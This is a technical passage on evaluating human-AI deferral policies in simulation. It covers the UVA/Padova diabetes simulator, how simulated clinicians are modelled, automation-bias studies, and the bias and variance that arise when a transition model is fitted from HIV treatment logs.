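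The diabetes simulator descends from a model by the universities of Virginia and Padova, usually called UVA/Padova. According to the 2026 review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova model in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical studies of closed-loop insulin control, in which software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts a pump. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the acceptance as covering preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. Preclinical trials come before tests in people and do not replace them. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in patients, and recommends using it to test extreme situations and stability and to rule out poor designs. A deferral policy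 that failed in the simulator would therefore be a bad candidate for a clinic.

How well the model matches people depends on the version. Another review from 2026, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, notes that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day and the dawn phenomenon (a rise in blood glucose in the early morning), so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added both effects, and its simulated days closely matched readings from real glucose sensors. The review still calls the simulator "validated only in silico". The two statements are compatible because matching the glucose curves of people on their usual treatment is easier than predicting what would happen to them under a new controller.

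Joshi and colleagues used simglucose, an open-source Python version of the simulator. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* also used an open-source version, because the proprietary one requires algorithms to run inside a block of Matlab's Simulink software. The simulator that the FDA accepted came with 300 patients, while simglucose has 30, of whom 10 are adolescents (*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*). Each episode in the SLTD study drew two adolescents, which allows 90 ordered pairs of different patients, so a thousand rollouts cover each pair about 11 times. The standard error therefore measures how precisely the rollouts estimate the average for these ten virtual adolescents, and running more rollouts doesn't add patients.

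The researchers also added the change from one adolescent into another, so evidence for the original simulator does not extend to it. Some change over the day is realistic. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version without a daily rhythm in insulin sensitivity and acknowledged that this can limit the significance of simulations with several meals. But a daily rhythm repeats, and a real teenager's metabolism does not turn into another teenager's within a day. The experiment is a fair test of whether SLTD can cope with a large, steady change. Its deferral frequency of 0.396 is little evidence of how often a real patient would need a clinician, because it depends on the speed of change the researchers chose.

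The policies see only the glucose band. Each band is about 29 mg/dL wide, and one runs from 58.5 to 87.8, so a policy can't tell low blood sugar from normal in that band. It also can't tell whether glucose is rising after a meal or falling after a dose. This missing information can make a policy worse, but the full simulator still scores it correctly.

Two details in the published tables need clarifying before anyone reuses the set-up. The tables have no band for readings between 321.6 and 350.8. The top insulin level starts at 11.5 units a minute, or more than 170 units over a 15-minute step, which is several times what an adolescent normally takes in a day. If that isn't a misprint, some rollouts may have reached conditions in which the simulator could never have been checked against patient data.

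### The simulated human

The simulator does not include a clinician, so someone has to write a simulated one. A fitted transition model also needs one, because line 3 of the rollout loop draws the human's action from the expert policy in both cases.

For diabetes, Joshi and colleagues trained both the simulated clinician and the machine by Q-learning. They made the clinician *epsilon-greedy*, meaning that with a small probability it ignores its training and picks an action at random. The main difference is that the clinician learned from patients who changed during the day. This is a reasonable way to create a human worth deferring to, but the clinician's 21-point lead is a gap between two programs with different training data, so it isn't evidence about real endocrinologists.

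Random mistakes are also an odd model of human error, since a wild overdose is as likely as a slightly wrong dose. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use a more natural model in their driving simulation. A car moves forward through a grid, and each cell it enters carries a penalty of 0 for road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. The simulated driver adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each penalty and steers for the cell with the lowest result. This driver picks grass over road 24% of the time, but hits another car when road is the alternative only about once in 5,000 choices. An epsilon-greedy driver that picked grass equally often would also hit the car 24% of the time. For experiments with ten teams, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues drew each driver's noise level between 0 and 4, so that the drivers differed in skill. Like the diabetes study, this one was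 designed to make the human useful, in this case by training the machine only on roads without traffic.

Both studies assume that the human acts the same way whether or not a machine has just handed over control. SLTD assumes that the human strictly follows the expert policy, and Joshi and colleagues leave large departures from it to future work. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that people often violate the assumption in practice.

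Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred on every photograph, but participants were told this for only some of them. They were right 61.9% of the time when told that the model had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing. Seeing the model's uncertain prediction lowered their accuracy. On photographs that the model had got wrong, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is below chance. The researchers suggest that telling people about the deferral made them concentrate harder.

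The effect on clinicians was the opposite. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. When the model withheld a prediction about one of the causes, the screen read "the model defers to you". Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time without AI and 42% of the time after a deferral, while their rate of unnecessary treatment barely changed (40% and 41%). Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had, although the study was too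 small to test that difference.

Neither result transfers directly to SLTD. In the clinicians' study, participants still saw the model's other predictions, whereas SLTD hands over the whole decision. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their own pattern to hold across datasets or levels of expertise. The studies do show that a handover can change people's decisions, and that the direction of the change is hard to predict.

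The HIV example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the human who takes over a failing patient forgets to switch drugs 31% of the time. Deferring on failing patients then gains 0.083 over never deferring, instead of 0.12. If the handover itself raises the lapses to 42%, the gain drops to 0.070. An evaluation with the human's solo error rate would overstate the benefit by about a fifth. (The rates come from a different disease and only serve as an illustration.)

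A second way to overrate the human is to estimate the expert policy from all cases when the state leaves out whatever makes a case hard. Deferred cases tend to be hard, so the estimated policy will be too accurate on them. In the wildlife photograph experiment, participants saw only photographs on which the model had deferred and were right about 60% of the time, while individual volunteers who had labelled the original collection were right 96.1% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had picked the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

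An evaluator can at least test how much the results depend on the assumed human by repeating the rollouts with a human who misses more, one who sometimes copies the machine, and one who is more careful after a handover. This is easy because only line 3 has to change. If the ranking of deferral policies stays the same, the details of the human matter less.

### When the human is busy

SLTD's rollouts simulate one patient at a time, so the clinician is always free. In the diabetes simulator, SLTD defers at about 38 of the 96 steps in a day. If each deferral took a clinician the full 15 minutes of a step, one clinician could cover 2.5 patients on average, provided the requests arrived evenly. But Joshi and colleagues found that the probability of deferral rises over the day as the simulated patient changes, so patients who started at the same hour would tend to need help at the same time.

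A constant deferral cost $c$ cannot represent a waiting cost that depends on the length of the queue, but the queue model of Saketos and colleagues can. Their experiments set the cost of a wrong answer at 1, a review at 0.25 and each round of waiting at 0.03 per case, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. In the last round, before the queue clears, one more deferral adds an expected waiting cost of 0.06 if nobody is waiting and 0.66 if seven cases are. Deferring is then the better choice only if the chance of a wrong answer is above 31% with an empty queue, or above 91% with seven cases waiting.

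Their experts are always right, however long the queue, but real experts may hurry or tire, as in the fatigue model of Zhang and colleagues. A simulated clinic would need both effects and a rule for what happens to a patient while the clinician is busy. If the machine keeps treating the patient, it acts at some steps where $g=1$, so the policy in use is no longer the combined policy that the evaluator set out to score.

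Such a simulation has to run many patients together with a shared clinician. The standard error formula $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ requires independent totals, but patients in the same queue delay one another, so the independent unit is the whole clinic-day. A thousand simulated patients spread over 20 clinic-days count as 20 observations, and the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the 20 daily averages.

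## Fitting the transition model and measuring its sampling error

The HIV rollouts use a model fitted to the log. *Parameter error* is the part of the final error that comes from estimating that model from finite data. In the examples below, it is several times larger than the Monte Carlo error.

### From records to probabilities

The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the probabilities that make the recorded transitions as likely as possible. For discrete states, let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the log has action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of those that led to $s'$. The logarithm of the likelihood is

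$$\sum_{s,a,s'} N(s,a,s')\,\log P(s'\mid s,a) \;+\; \text{terms without } P$$

and it is highest at

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

If 30 patients with a failing virus switched drugs and 15 of them recovered, the estimated chance of recovery after a switch is 0.5. The terms without $P$ contain the probabilities of the clinicians' treatment choices, so the evaluator can fit the model without knowing them, as long as the state includes whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, stress this advantage because real records often lack full information about the logging policy.

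The evaluator can *pool* the counts over all visits to get one table of probabilities for the whole episode, or fit a separate table $\hat P_t$ to each visit.

Counting fails for continuous states because hardly any two patients have exactly the same viral load. A common substitute is to model the next state as normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the current state and the action. In the simplest version, the next viral load (on a log scale) is a linear function of the current one plus random noise, with a separate line for each drug combination. Maximum likelihood then fits each line by least squares and estimates the noise variance as the average squared residual. This estimate is too low on average, by 10% for a line with two coefficients fitted to 20 records, so the model makes extreme outcomes too rare.

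Joshi and colleagues use a normal model in learning the deferral rule, with a separate mean and spread for each state–action pair. Their appendix doesn't explain how they pool records from similar states. Without some pooling, nearly every pair would have one record or none.

### Two kinds of error in one estimate

For a small discrete problem, the backward calculation that works in a known simulator also works in the fitted model. It starts from $\hat V_{T+1}(s)=0$:

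$$\hat V_t(s)=\sum_a \pi_g(a\mid s,t)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Replacing the reward with $g(s,t)/T$ gives the deferral frequency. With 100 states and 25 actions, one backward step takes about 250,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. Since there are no rollouts, only parameter error remains.

*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) separates the two sources of variation with two thought experiments. In the first, the model stays fixed and the evaluator simulates many episodes, whose totals differ by chance. In the second, the evaluator repeatedly collects a new log, fits a new model to it and compares the average outcomes across models. Averaging over more episodes reduces the first kind of variation but not the second.

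A two-step example shows how far apart they can be. A patient starts out stable and at each step stays stable with probability $q=0.8$, earning a reward of 1 each time. Once the illness flares up, the patient earns nothing more. The true value is $q+q^2=1.44$. The evaluator doesn't know $q$ and estimates it from 10 independent transitions of stable patients, pooled over both steps. This table lists the logs the evaluator might get:

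| Patients who stayed stable, out of 10 | Probability of such a log | Value in the fitted model | Two standard errors from 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.03 | 0.75 or less | 0.052 or less |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.055 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 0.051 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 1.71 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 0 |

In 7 logs out of 10, the fitted value is wrong by at least 0.25, while the error bar from the rollouts is about 0.05. In the worst case, shown in the last row, all 10 patients happen to stay stable, so the fitted model has no flare-ups, every rollout returns 2, and the evaluator reports 2.00 ± 0.

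The average fitted value over all possible logs follows from the variance of the estimate $\hat q$, which is $q(1-q)/n$ for $n$ transitions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat q+\hat q^2]=q+q^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)=1.44+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{10}=1.456$$

The estimate is therefore biased upwards by 0.016, even though $\hat q$ is unbiased. The model uses the same $\hat q$ at both steps, so the estimate depends on its square, and an overestimate raises the value by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

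The standard deviation is about 0.32, or 20 times the bias, so correcting the bias would leave the estimate almost as unreliable as before. (The usual linear approximation, $(1+2q)\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, gives 0.33.) Reducing the parameter error to the size of the Monte Carlo error from 1,000 rollouts would take about 1,700 transitions.

### The general formula for a fixed policy

Mannor and colleagues derived the bias for any finite number of states when one pooled model applies at every step. They worked with episodes that never end, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ as much as a reward now, for a *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1. If $Y$ lists the true value of each starting state and $\hat Y$ the values in the fitted model, then

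$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y]-Y\;\approx\;\gamma^2XQY+\gamma XB$$

The symbols are:

- $P$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the policy, and $X=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The entry $X_{ij}$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $j$ by an episode that starts in state $i$.
- $P_i^a$ is the row of true next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $i$, and $R_i^a$ is the row of average rewards for each possible next state.
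- $\pi(a\mid i)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $i$, and $N_i^a$ is the number of recorded transitions from state $i$ under that action.
- $M_i^a=\mathrm{diag}(P_i^a)-(P_i^a)^\top P_i^a$ measures how variable a single next state is, and $C_i=\sum_a \pi(a\mid i)^2M_i^a/N_i^a$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated probabilities of leaving state $i$.
- $Q$ is a matrix with entries $Q_{ij}=(C_i)_{j\cdot}X_{\cdot i}$, where the subscripts select row $j$ of $C_i$ and column $i$ of $X$.
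- $B$ is a vector with entries $B_i=\sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid i)^2}{N_i^a}R_i^aM_i^aX_{\cdot i}$.

Both terms contain column $i$ of $X$, the expected number of visits to state $i$ from each starting state. They describe the effect of using the same estimation error more than once in an episode. If the log gives too high a probability for a transition that tends to lead back to state $i$, the simulated episode uses that overestimate again when it returns. If every possible next state has the same expected number of later visits to $i$, then $M_i^aX_{\cdot i}=0$ and state $i$ adds no bias. The second term also disappears when the reward depends only on the current state and action.

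The stable patient gives a check on the formula. With no limit on the number of steps, the value is $q/(1-\gamma q)$, or 3.70 at $\gamma=0.98$, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{\gamma\,q(1-q)}{n(1-\gamma q)^3}$$

which is also what a second-order Taylor expansion of $q/(1-\gamma q)$ gives. With 100 transitions, the bias is about 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.86. With 400, they are about 0.04 and 0.43. Four times the data cuts the bias to a quarter but the standard deviation only to a half. In general, if $N$ is the count for the least-recorded state–action pair that the policy uses, the bias shrinks like $1/N$ and the standard deviation like $1/\sqrt N$.

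These results treat the counts $N_i^a$ as fixed and positive. They also require a policy chosen without using the same records, because choosing it from those records adds a separate upward bias.

### How large the errors were for a mail-order company

Mannor and colleagues tested their formulas on data from 1.72 million customers of a company that sold women's clothes by catalogue. At each mailing date, the company decided whether to send each customer a catalogue. Each customer's state was one of 64 types, based on how recently they had bought something, how many items they had bought and the average price. The researchers treated the model fitted to all 164 million observations as the truth, then fitted separate models to small parts of the data.

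They first made 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations. At a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing, the value of a customer was $28.54 in the full data. The subsample estimates averaged $28.65, so there was hardly any bias, but their standard deviation was $0.97. A company with only one such subsample could easily have had an estimate that was wrong by $2. The estimates varied this much even though a typical subsample had about 1,400 observations for each transition that occurred, and the average error in a transition probability was only 0.0006.

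To see the effect of the discount factor, they used 100 subsamples of about 1.6 million observations each:

| Discount factor | Mailings ahead | Standard deviation, % of value | Bias, % of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 3.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.991 | 111 | 3.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 5.26 | 2.38 |

The second column is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of mailings ahead that the calculation covers. Increasing it from 50 to 250 multiplies the bias by almost 6 but the standard deviation by only 1.6, because the bias depends on how often the calculation reuses the model's errors.

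The standard deviation is about the same at a discount factor of 0.5 as at 0.98. At 0.5, mailings after the next one carry little weight, so most of the error probably comes from estimating how much customers spend rather than from estimating the transitions. In a deferral evaluation, the reward is often a known function of the state, which would remove this part of the error. The HIV percentages could be smaller for that reason, or larger because 32,960 patients are far fewer than 1.72 million customers.

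The printed figures do not follow the $1/\sqrt N$ rule closely. The standard deviation at 0.98 was 3.4% with 657,000 observations per subsample and should have dropped to about 2.2% with 1.6 million, but it was still 3.3%. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper on the same customers, split the data into segments without dividing any customer's history. When the segments grew 25-fold, the standard deviation fell only from $0.35 to $0.16, whereas the rule predicts $0.07. If the mix of customers differed between segments, that difference would not average out, but neither paper explains the gap.

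In the 2007 paper, by contrast, the formulas gave error bars of about the right size. At a discount factor of 0.98, the full-data value was within one estimated standard deviation 69% of the time and within two 96% of the time, close to the 68% and 95% of a normal distribution. At 0.996, the figures dropped to 63% and 92%. An evaluator with patient records can check the rate directly by refitting the model to halves and quarters of the patients.

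### A separate fit for each step

Fitting each step separately removes the bias caused by reusing an estimate. In the two-step example, the estimated value becomes $\hat q_1+\hat q_1\hat q_2$, where $\hat q_1$ and $\hat q_2$ are fitted to different transitions. If those transitions are independent, the mean of the product is $q\times q$, so the mean of the estimated value is exactly 1.44.

The same argument works for longer episodes, even though the patients in the log at step 2 are there because of what happened at step 1. Let $P_t$ now be the matrix of state-to-state probabilities at step $t$ under the combined policy, $r_t$ the vector of expected rewards and $d_1$ the distribution of starting states. Then

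$$V=d_1^\top\big(r_1+P_1r_2+P_1P_2r_3+\dots+P_1P_2\cdots P_{T-1}r_T\big)$$

The fitted value has $\hat P_t$ in place of each $P_t$. Now take everything in the log up to the actions at step $t$ as given, and call it $\mathcal D_t$. The matrices $\hat P_1,\dots,\hat P_{t-1}$ are then fixed numbers. The next states are still unknown, and each is a new draw from the true probabilities, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat P_t\mid\mathcal D_t]=P_t$ as long as every state–action pair in use has at least one record. It follows that

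$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat P_1\cdots\hat P_{t-1}\hat P_t\mid\mathcal D_t\big]=\hat P_1\cdots\hat P_{t-1}P_t$$

Repeating this for step $t-1$, then $t-2$, and so on replaces every estimated matrix with the true one. Mannor and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. If "suppressed at visit 2" and "suppressed at visit 3" count as different states, no episode can return to a state it has left, and both bias terms in the formula are zero.

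Only state-action pairs with no records at a given step cause bias. Yin and Wang set the transition probabilities for these pairs to zero, so the estimate leaves out everything that would have followed. Suppose eight patients in the log are stable at the second step and the clinicians gave each of them the treatment under evaluation with probability 0.3. The chance that none of them got it is $0.7^8$, or about 6%, so the second step's expected contribution to the value falls from 0.64 to 0.60. With 20 patients the chance is below 0.1%. Yin and Wang prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the log grows, provided the logging policy visits every pair with positive probability.

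The argument doesn't apply to a normal model of continuous states. In that model, the value is usually a nonlinear function of the fitted mean and variance, for instance when the reward is 1 for a viral load below some threshold, so the value estimate can be biased even for a single step.

Fitting each step separately leaves less data for each estimate. In the two-step example, using 5 transitions at each step instead of pooling all 10 raises the standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.35. The increase is smaller than halving the data might suggest because errors in $\hat q_1$ and $\hat q_2$ can partly cancel, whereas a pooled model has the same error at both steps. The standard deviation rises much more when the transitions are unevenly split, reaching 0.73 with 1 at the first step and 9 at the second.

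If the dynamics change between steps, pooling introduces an error that more data won't remove. Suppose the chance of staying stable falls from 0.8 at the first step to 0.6 at the second. The true value is then 1.28, but with equal numbers of records from both steps, the pooled estimate of that chance approaches 0.7 and the estimated value approaches 1.19. For HIV, where the virus adapts to the drugs, separate fits are safer if there are enough patients, and pooling neighbouring visits is a reasonable compromise if there aren't.

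### When the number of records depends on the outcomes

The two-step example and the general formula both treated the number of transitions as fixed. In real logs, each patient is followed over time, and the number of transitions a patient adds can depend on how the patient fares. Karabag and Topcu (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dependent Samples*, show that the pooled estimates of the transition probabilities are then biased even before they are squared or multiplied.

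Suppose the log follows one stable patient until the first flare-up. If the flare-up comes at the $k$-th transition, the estimated chance of a flare-up is $1/k$. The true chance is 0.2, but the average of $1/k$ is 0.40, so on average the model gives this patient a 60% chance of staying stable instead of 80%. In Karabag and Topcu's example, which has this structure, the bias can be as large as 0.22 with one path and falls to about 0.016 with 10.

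A fixed length of follow-up does not solve the problem. With a log of one patient followed for two steps, the possibilities are:

| What happened | Probability | Value, pooled fit | Value, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare-up at the first step | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable, then a flare-up | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Stable twice | 0.64 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.40 | 1.44 |

The pooled estimate is now too low on average, whereas it was too high with 10 independent transitions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a pooled model overestimates the value of every policy. Fitting each step separately avoids the problem because each patient adds at most one record per step, and the number of patients who reach a step is fixed before that step's outcomes occur.

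Karabag and Topcu mention another unbiased option, using only the first transition from each state in each path, but this discards most of the data. They also prove that the dependence doesn't change the order of the number of paths required for a given accuracy. For a large log, the dependence is minor compared with the parameter error that any finite sample has.

They also propose a deliberately biased estimator for systems that nearly always do the same thing. It adds $\sqrt n$ imaginary records to the most common outcome. With 10 transitions and $q=0.8$, this lowers the mean squared error of $\hat q$ from 0.016 to about 0.013, but raises the average estimate to about 0.85 and the average value to about 1.57. That would be a poor trade-off for comparing deferral policies, because it makes rare failures look rarer and preventing them is often the reason to defer.

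### The error in the gain from deferring

Yin and Wang's analysis also gives the size of the parameter error for separate fits. When everyone starts in the same state, the variance of the fitted value is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)\approx\sum_{t,s,a}\frac{\big[d_t(s)\,\pi_g(a\mid s,t)\big]^2}{N_t(s,a)}\;\mathrm{Var}\big[r+V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

where $d_t(s)$ is the chance that the evaluated policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, and $N_t(s,a)$ is the expected number of records of that pair at that step. A pair matters most if the evaluated policy meets it often, the log seldom has it, and a lot depends on what comes next.

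The three-visit HIV example, in which the machine never switches drugs and the human always does, shows what this means for a deferral policy. Suppose the log has 200 patients, all suppressed at first, whose clinicians switched drugs 80% of the time whatever the state. The last two columns contain the variance that each pair adds to the estimated value of deferring on failing patients, and to the estimated gain of 0.12 over never deferring:

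| Pair | Expected records | Added to variance of the value | Added to variance of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 1, suppressed, same pills | 40 | 0.0076 | 0.0008 |
| Visit 2, suppressed, same pills | 34 | 0.0030 | 0 |
| Visit 2, failing, switched | 22 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Visit 2, failing, same pills | 6 | 0 | 0.0014 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The gain has a smaller error than the value because both rules treat suppressed patients the same way, so much of the error cancels. The estimated gain is still 0.12 ± 0.11 at two standard deviations, so this log provides barely enough evidence that deferring helps. With common random numbers, 1,000 rollouts in the fitted model would give an error bar of about 0.02. Reducing the error from the fitted parameters to the same size would take more than 6,000 patients.

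The six or so failing patients who stayed on their pills contribute the most to the gain's variance. The deferral rule never leaves a failing patient on the same pills, but the gain is measured against never deferring, so it depends on what would happen to failing patients who stayed on them. If clinicians nearly always switch failing patients, even a large log of their decisions will have few such cases.

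Yin and Wang show that, for episodes of length $T$ and $n$ patients, the expected squared error grows at most like $T^2/n$ once the log has enough records of every state-action pair. Since the value can also grow in proportion to $T$, the percentage error need not get worse with longer episodes. In their simulation with two states, two actions and 1,024 logged episodes, the percentage error levelled off as the horizon grew. An older estimator, which reweights transitions by how much more likely the evaluated policy was than the logging policy to take each action, had a percentage error that grew like $\sqrt T$. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the theoretical lower limit for the squared error also grows like $T^2$, so no method could remove this dependence on the horizon.

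Yin and Wang note that, in large samples, averaging the logged totals is less efficient than fitting a model step by step, even when the log comes from the policy under evaluation. The fitted model estimates what follows a given state from every patient who was in it, including those who reached it by a different route.

### Estimating parameter error from a single log

An evaluator has one log and can't collect hundreds more, but the formulas still work with the fitted probabilities in place of the true ones. Mannor and colleagues calculated the error bars in their test this way. For models without a formula, the evaluator can estimate the parameter error with a *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws patients from the log at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, refits the model, and recalculates the value of the same deferral policy. The standard deviation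 of these values over a few hundred repetitions is the estimate. The evaluator draws whole patients because one patient's visits aren't independent of one another.

Neither method works when an outcome is missing from the log. If all 10 patients in the two-step example stayed stable, every bootstrap sample also has 10 stable patients, and the formula contains the factor $\hat q(1-\hat q)=0$. Both methods therefore give a sampling error of zero, although the estimated value is 0.56 too high. A posterior distribution avoids this false certainty. If the prior adds one imaginary record of each outcome, the chance of staying stable has a posterior mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which makes the standard deviation of the value about 0.22.

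One of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons suggests that parameter error is substantial in the HIV data. When SLTD learned from one sampled model instead of 200, its score in the first HIV study fell from 14.792 to 9.311. In the toy problem it fell only from 8.029 to 8.011. This comparison measures how parameter uncertainty affects the learned rule. To estimate the error in the scores themselves, they would have to keep the rule fixed, refit the scoring model to resampled patients and report how much the value varies.

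## Finding where the fitted model is wrong

Parameter error shrinks as the log grows, but a fitted model can have other errors that more patients of the same kind won't fix. The log may lack treatments that the evaluated policy uses, the equations may have the wrong form, or clinicians may have acted on something that nobody recorded. An exact formula for the error in the estimated value shows which of these mistakes matter for a given deferral policy.

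### An exact formula for the error

Suppose the starting states and the rewards are right, so only the fitted transition probabilities can be wrong. The fitted value of a state then differs from its true value only in what comes next:

$$\hat V_t(s)-V_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_g(a\mid s,t)\sum_{s'}\Big[\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)\hat V_{t+1}(s')-P_t(s'\mid s,a)V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Adding and subtracting $P_t\hat V_{t+1}$ turns the square bracket into

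$$\big(\hat P_t-P_t\big)\hat V_{t+1}+P_t\big(\hat V_{t+1}-V_{t+1}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the model's error in predicting one step ahead, weighted by the value the model gives to each next state. The right-hand term is the error in value one step later, averaged over the states that patients really reach. The same substitution works on that later error, and so on until the last step, where no transition follows and the two values agree. Write the one-step error as

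$$\delta_t(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)-P_t(s'\mid s,a)\big]\hat V_{t+1}(s')$$

and let $d_t(s)$ be the chance that a real patient under the combined policy is in state $s$ at step $t$. Then

$$\hat V-V=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{s}d_t(s)\sum_a\pi_g(a\mid s,t)\,\delta_t(s,a)$$

Since $g$ is always 0 or 1, the sum splits into deferred and machine-controlled steps:

$$\hat V-V=\underbrace{\sum_{t,s}d_t(s)\,g(s,t)\sum_a\pi_{\text{exp}}(a\mid s,t)\,\delta_t(s,a)}_{\text{human acts}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t,s}d_t(s)\,\big(1-g(s,t)\big)\sum_a\pi_{\text{tar}}(a\mid s,t)\,\delta_t(s,a)}_{\text{machine acts}}$$

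In the three-visit HIV example, the log had no patients who stayed on the same pills, and treating their next states as equally likely gave two different rules the same value of 2.0. The formula shows where the errors came from:

| Visit and treatment | Never defer | Defer on failing patients |
|---|---|---|
| Visit 1, suppressed, same pills | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Visit 2, suppressed, same pills | −0.14 | −0.14 |
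| Visit 2, failing, same pills | +0.12 | does not occur |
| Visit 2, failing, switched | does not occur | 0 |
| Total error | −0.22 | −0.34 |

The deferred step adds no error if the log is large, because the log came from the same human and so has the right probabilities for switching. The two errors for suppressed patients are the same under both rules, so they cancel when the rules are compared. The estimated gain is 0 instead of 0.12 only because the fitted model is wrong about failing patients who stay on their pills. An evaluator who checked only the treatments that the deferral rule uses would miss this error.

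### How large the error can get

Nobody can calculate $\delta_t$ without the true probabilities, but a limit on the one-step error gives a limit on the error in value. Let $e$ be the largest *total variation* error, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fitted values at step $t+1$ differ by at most $T-t$, so $\delta_t$ is at most $e(T-t)$. Summing over the steps gives

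$$|\hat V-V|\le e\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

With 15 steps and $e=0.02$, the limit is 2.1 out of a possible 15.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this is too high. The sum allows a further 2% of the probability to go wrong at every step, even for simulated patients whose course has already gone wrong. They instead follow the share of probability on which the model and the truth still agree, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ transitions. That gives

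$$|\hat V-V|\le T-\frac{1-(1-e)^T}{e}$$

or 1.93 in the same example. The improvement is larger for long episodes. With 96 steps, the old limit is 91 out of 96 and the new one is 53.

No tighter limit can be computed from $e$ and $T$ alone, because the error reaches this one exactly when every patient actually stays well forever but the model moves 2% of the remaining patients at each step into a state that never earns anything again. Real models rarely err this way at every step. In the HIV example, the limit for deferring on failing patients is 0.56 and the actual error is 0.34. For never deferring, the limit is 1.04 and the actual error is only 0.22, because the model underestimates how well suppressed patients will do and overestimates how well failing patients will do, and these errors partly cancel.

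This limit is too wide to rank deferral policies. Rewards in Joshi and colleagues' toy problem range from −5 to 1, so a fitted model with $e=0.02$ could have an error of up to 11.6 points, which is more than SLTD's 9.8-point lead over the machine alone. The exact formula is more useful for choosing which probabilities to check, namely those for treatments that the policy uses often, in states where the next outcome changes the expected total a lot.

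### Treatments and patients missing from the log

The fitted model should be more reliable on deferred steps because the log contains many human decisions, but only if the simulated human is the one who produced the log and takes over patients like those in the log.

The HIV studies don't clearly meet either condition. In the first, the human side uses second-line therapy from 2020 guidelines, but the log ends in 2018. The therapies in both studies are among the 25 most common combinations in the data, so the log has records of each, but it may not have them for patients at the stage when SLTD defers. SLTD is meant to defer early, before the virus becomes resistant. If clinicians kept second-line drugs for patients with resistance, the log would have few records of early switches.

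The machine can also create states that clinicians rarely allow. Suppose clinicians leave only 5% of failing patients on the same pills at each visit, and 90% of those are still failing at the next. Of 1,000 failing patients in the log, about 2 will have stayed on the pills twice and still be failing. With a machine that never switches pills, 810 would be. If the rule then defers, the human takes over a patient with a long-standing failure, and the model was fitted on almost no data about how such a patient responds to any drug.

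Software still has to put some number into an empty cell. In the three-visit example, suppose the log covers every treatment except keeping a failing patient on the same pills. The true chance of recovery there is 0.1, and the true gain from deferring on failing patients is 0.12. Common ways of filling the cell give these results:

| What fills the empty cell | Chance of recovery | Value of never deferring | Gain from deferring |
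|---|---|---|---|
| The patient stays in the same state | 0 | 2.19 | 0.15 |
| A prior with equal imaginary records | 0.5 | 2.34 | 0 |
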